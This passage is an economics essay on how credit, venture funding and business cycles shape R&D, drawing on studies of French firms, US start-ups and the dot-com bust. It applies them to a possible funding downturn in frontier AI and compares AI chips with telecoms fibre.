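Whether companies behave this way depends on whether they can borrow. *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues, 2012) followed 13,000 French firms from 1994 to 2004. Firms with easy access to credit tended to do more R&D in bad times, whereas firms short of credit tended to do less. In the most constrained firms, R&D fell sharply in recessions and rose by less in recoveries, so some of the research never happened. The pattern appeared only in industries that depend heavily on outside finance or have few physical assets to borrow against.

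AI companies depend heavily on outside finance, but they can use their data centres and chips as collateral. Because chips lose value quickly, lenders will rely on them less in a slump than they do now.

For the economy as a whole, R&D usually falls with output. Ouyang (2007), in *On the Cyclicality of R&D*, found this pattern in 20 American manufacturing industries between 1958 and 1998, and suggested that a shortage of cash might be one cause. Barlevy (2007) proposed another. He argued that an inventor's profits shrink as rivals copy the invention, so companies prefer to innovate during booms, when the first few months of sales are worth most. Sedgley, Burger and Tan cite supporting evidence from Fabrizio and Tsolmon (2014), who found that R&D follows the business cycle more closely in industries where products become obsolete quickly and patents give little protection.

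Frontier AI fits that description closely. A model may lead for only a few months, and open-weight developers soon offer something similar at a lower price. By Barlevy's argument, even a rich company would therefore have a reason to delay an expensive training run until customers were spending again, though it might lose its lead to a rival that didn't wait.

The technology boom of the 1990s shows how much of a research boom can depend on investors. *Financing innovation and growth* (Brown, Fazzari and Petersen, 2009) estimated how cash flow and money raised by selling shares affected R&D at American high-tech companies. Both had significant effects at young companies but not at mature ones. The effects at young companies were large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the 1990s R&D boom.

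By this evidence, research at Google or Microsoft should be much less sensitive to the stock market than research at OpenAI. But the results may understate the risk at mature companies, because several hyperscalers now spend more on capital projects than their operations bring in, which few mature companies did in the 1990s.

After the boom ended, American R&D fell by 2.2 per cent in real terms in 2002, the first fall in almost 50 years, according to the US National Science Foundation's *Research and Development*. It then grew by 3.9 per cent in 2003 and by a projected 4.7 per cent in 2004. Growth resumed quickly, but R&D had been growing by 6 per cent a year before the bust, and by 2004 it was still about 11 per cent below that trend.

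Capital spending fell much more than research. American businesses raised their inflation-adjusted investment in computers, communications equipment and software by 24 per cent a year from 1995 to 2000, then cut it by nearly 11 per cent in 2001. Most research budgets pay for scientists and engineers, whom companies hesitate to dismiss because they are hard to replace. Much of the money for frontier AI research goes to computing power, so this research could shrink as fast as capital spending usually does. Long contracts for chips would delay this at some companies.

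The consequences can also take years to show. Mezzanotti and Simcoe studied companies that had to refinance their debts during the 2008 financial crisis. These companies cut R&D substantially, mostly basic and applied research rather than the later work of turning results into products. The effect appeared in their citation-weighted patents after three years. An AI company that made similar cuts would keep releasing improved models for some time while doing less of the research that later models depend on.

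### Start-ups and risky ideas

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, tested the common claim that recessions produce the best companies because investors become more careful. They took 12,285 American start-ups that received their first venture capital between 1985 and 2004, followed them until 2010, and compared those funded in quarters when investors were backing many new companies with those funded in quieter quarters.

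| | Busy quarters | Quiet quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of start-ups that failed | 32% | 18% |
| Share that went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value on going public | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents in the three years after first funding | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent over three years | 8.4 | 5.5 |

The last three rows cover only companies that went public. Multiplying the share that went public by their average value gives about $38 million per start-up in the busy quarters and $26 million in the quiet ones. So the booms produced more failures but also more value per start-up, at least from those that went public.

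These raw averages could mislead if companies from busy quarters happened to go public when share prices were high. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf therefore compared companies that went public in the same year and adjusted for industry, age, revenue and money raised. Moving from a fairly quiet quarter (the 25th percentile) to a fairly busy one (the 75th) still added $54 million to a company's value when it went public. It also raised the chance of failure from 20 to 35 per cent.

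Investors might put more money into start-ups when there are more exciting ideas around, so the study separated the effect of money from that of ideas by using how much buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds purchase established companies, so their fundraising should have little to do with new inventions. But pension funds and university endowments tend to increase their investments in buyout funds and venture capital at the same time. The part of venture investment that followed buyout fundraising had an even stronger effect. Plentiful money apparently makes investors more willing to gamble on strange ideas, and the most experienced investors gain most from doing so.

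*How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) examined the effect of recessions, using 2.68 million American patents from 1976 to 2017. The share of patents that came from venture-backed companies fell by 5.6 per cent in recessions, even after adjusting for the lower level of venture investment. In normal times these companies' patents were 2.5 times as likely as others to be among the most-cited 1 per cent, but in recessions they were only twice as likely.

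Early-stage companies accounted for the whole decline. Investors made about 30 per cent fewer early-stage deals in recessions, while the number of late-stage deals hardly changed. Start-ups that had raised money in the six months before a recession kept up the quality of their patents, which suggests that a shortage of capital, not of good ideas, caused the decline. Existing companies didn't become less inventive either. Investors mainly backed less inventive newcomers, and gave more of their money to companies they already owned.

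A correction in AI would therefore probably do the most harm to small laboratories trying alternatives to today's methods. That would hardly affect the next few frontier models, which come from companies well past the early stage. It could matter more later if today's methods stopped improving and the alternatives had been abandoned for lack of money. Patents are a crude measure, though, and AI researchers publish many important ideas without patenting them.

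### Why AI chips are not like fibre

The telecoms analogy depends on assets staying useful until demand arrives. Fibre could sit unused for decades and still be useful, but AI chips lose most of their value within a few years.

Fibre also had far more spare capacity than AI chips do. At 5 per cent use, it could absorb more than four years of traffic growth, with traffic doubling each year. In real tests compared by Epoch AI, AI chips reached about 65 per cent of their peak calculating speed. Even if engineers could recover all the rest, usable compute would increase by a factor of 1.5, which is less than six months of growth at 2.5-fold a year.

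Operators improved old fibre by attaching new equipment to it, but an old chip gets no faster while the new chips it competes with improve. If price-performance keeps rising by 49 per cent a year, a dollar spent on new chips will buy about seven times as much compute after five years as it did at the start.

Parts of an AI data centre do resemble fibre, because buildings, cooling systems and power connections can serve several generations of chips. Google spends about a third of its technical investment on things other than servers and networking equipment. A very large data centre or power plant takes two or three years to build, so if a bust left many powered buildings half empty, companies could quickly fill them with new chips once funding returned, and recovery would be faster than after earlier halts in construction.

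But the biggest difference is that frontier training has needed more compute every year, while internet companies could reach more people and carry more traffic on networks that already existed. Companies could likewise find many new uses for today's AI models on the chips they have, but using existing chips isn't enough to keep frontier training growing. For frontier AI, the slower progress from 10- to 100-gigabit links is a warning sign, and it is more relevant than the growth in traffic.

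The strongest reason to expect a better outcome than in telecoms is that AI's funders include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which have profitable businesses outside AI. Many telecoms builders had little income and large debts, and WorldCom's bankruptcy in 2002 was then the largest in American history. The four technology companies are closer to Intel in 2001, which cut its capital spending in half and still delivered its next generation of chips. Specialised cloud firms that borrow to buy chips look much more like the telecoms builders, and OpenAI falls somewhere in between.

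Intel could protect its research because most of its capital spending went on making more of what it already sold. But an AI company needs chips both to serve customers and to run experiments, so if it halved its chip purchases, it would eventually have to choose between the two.
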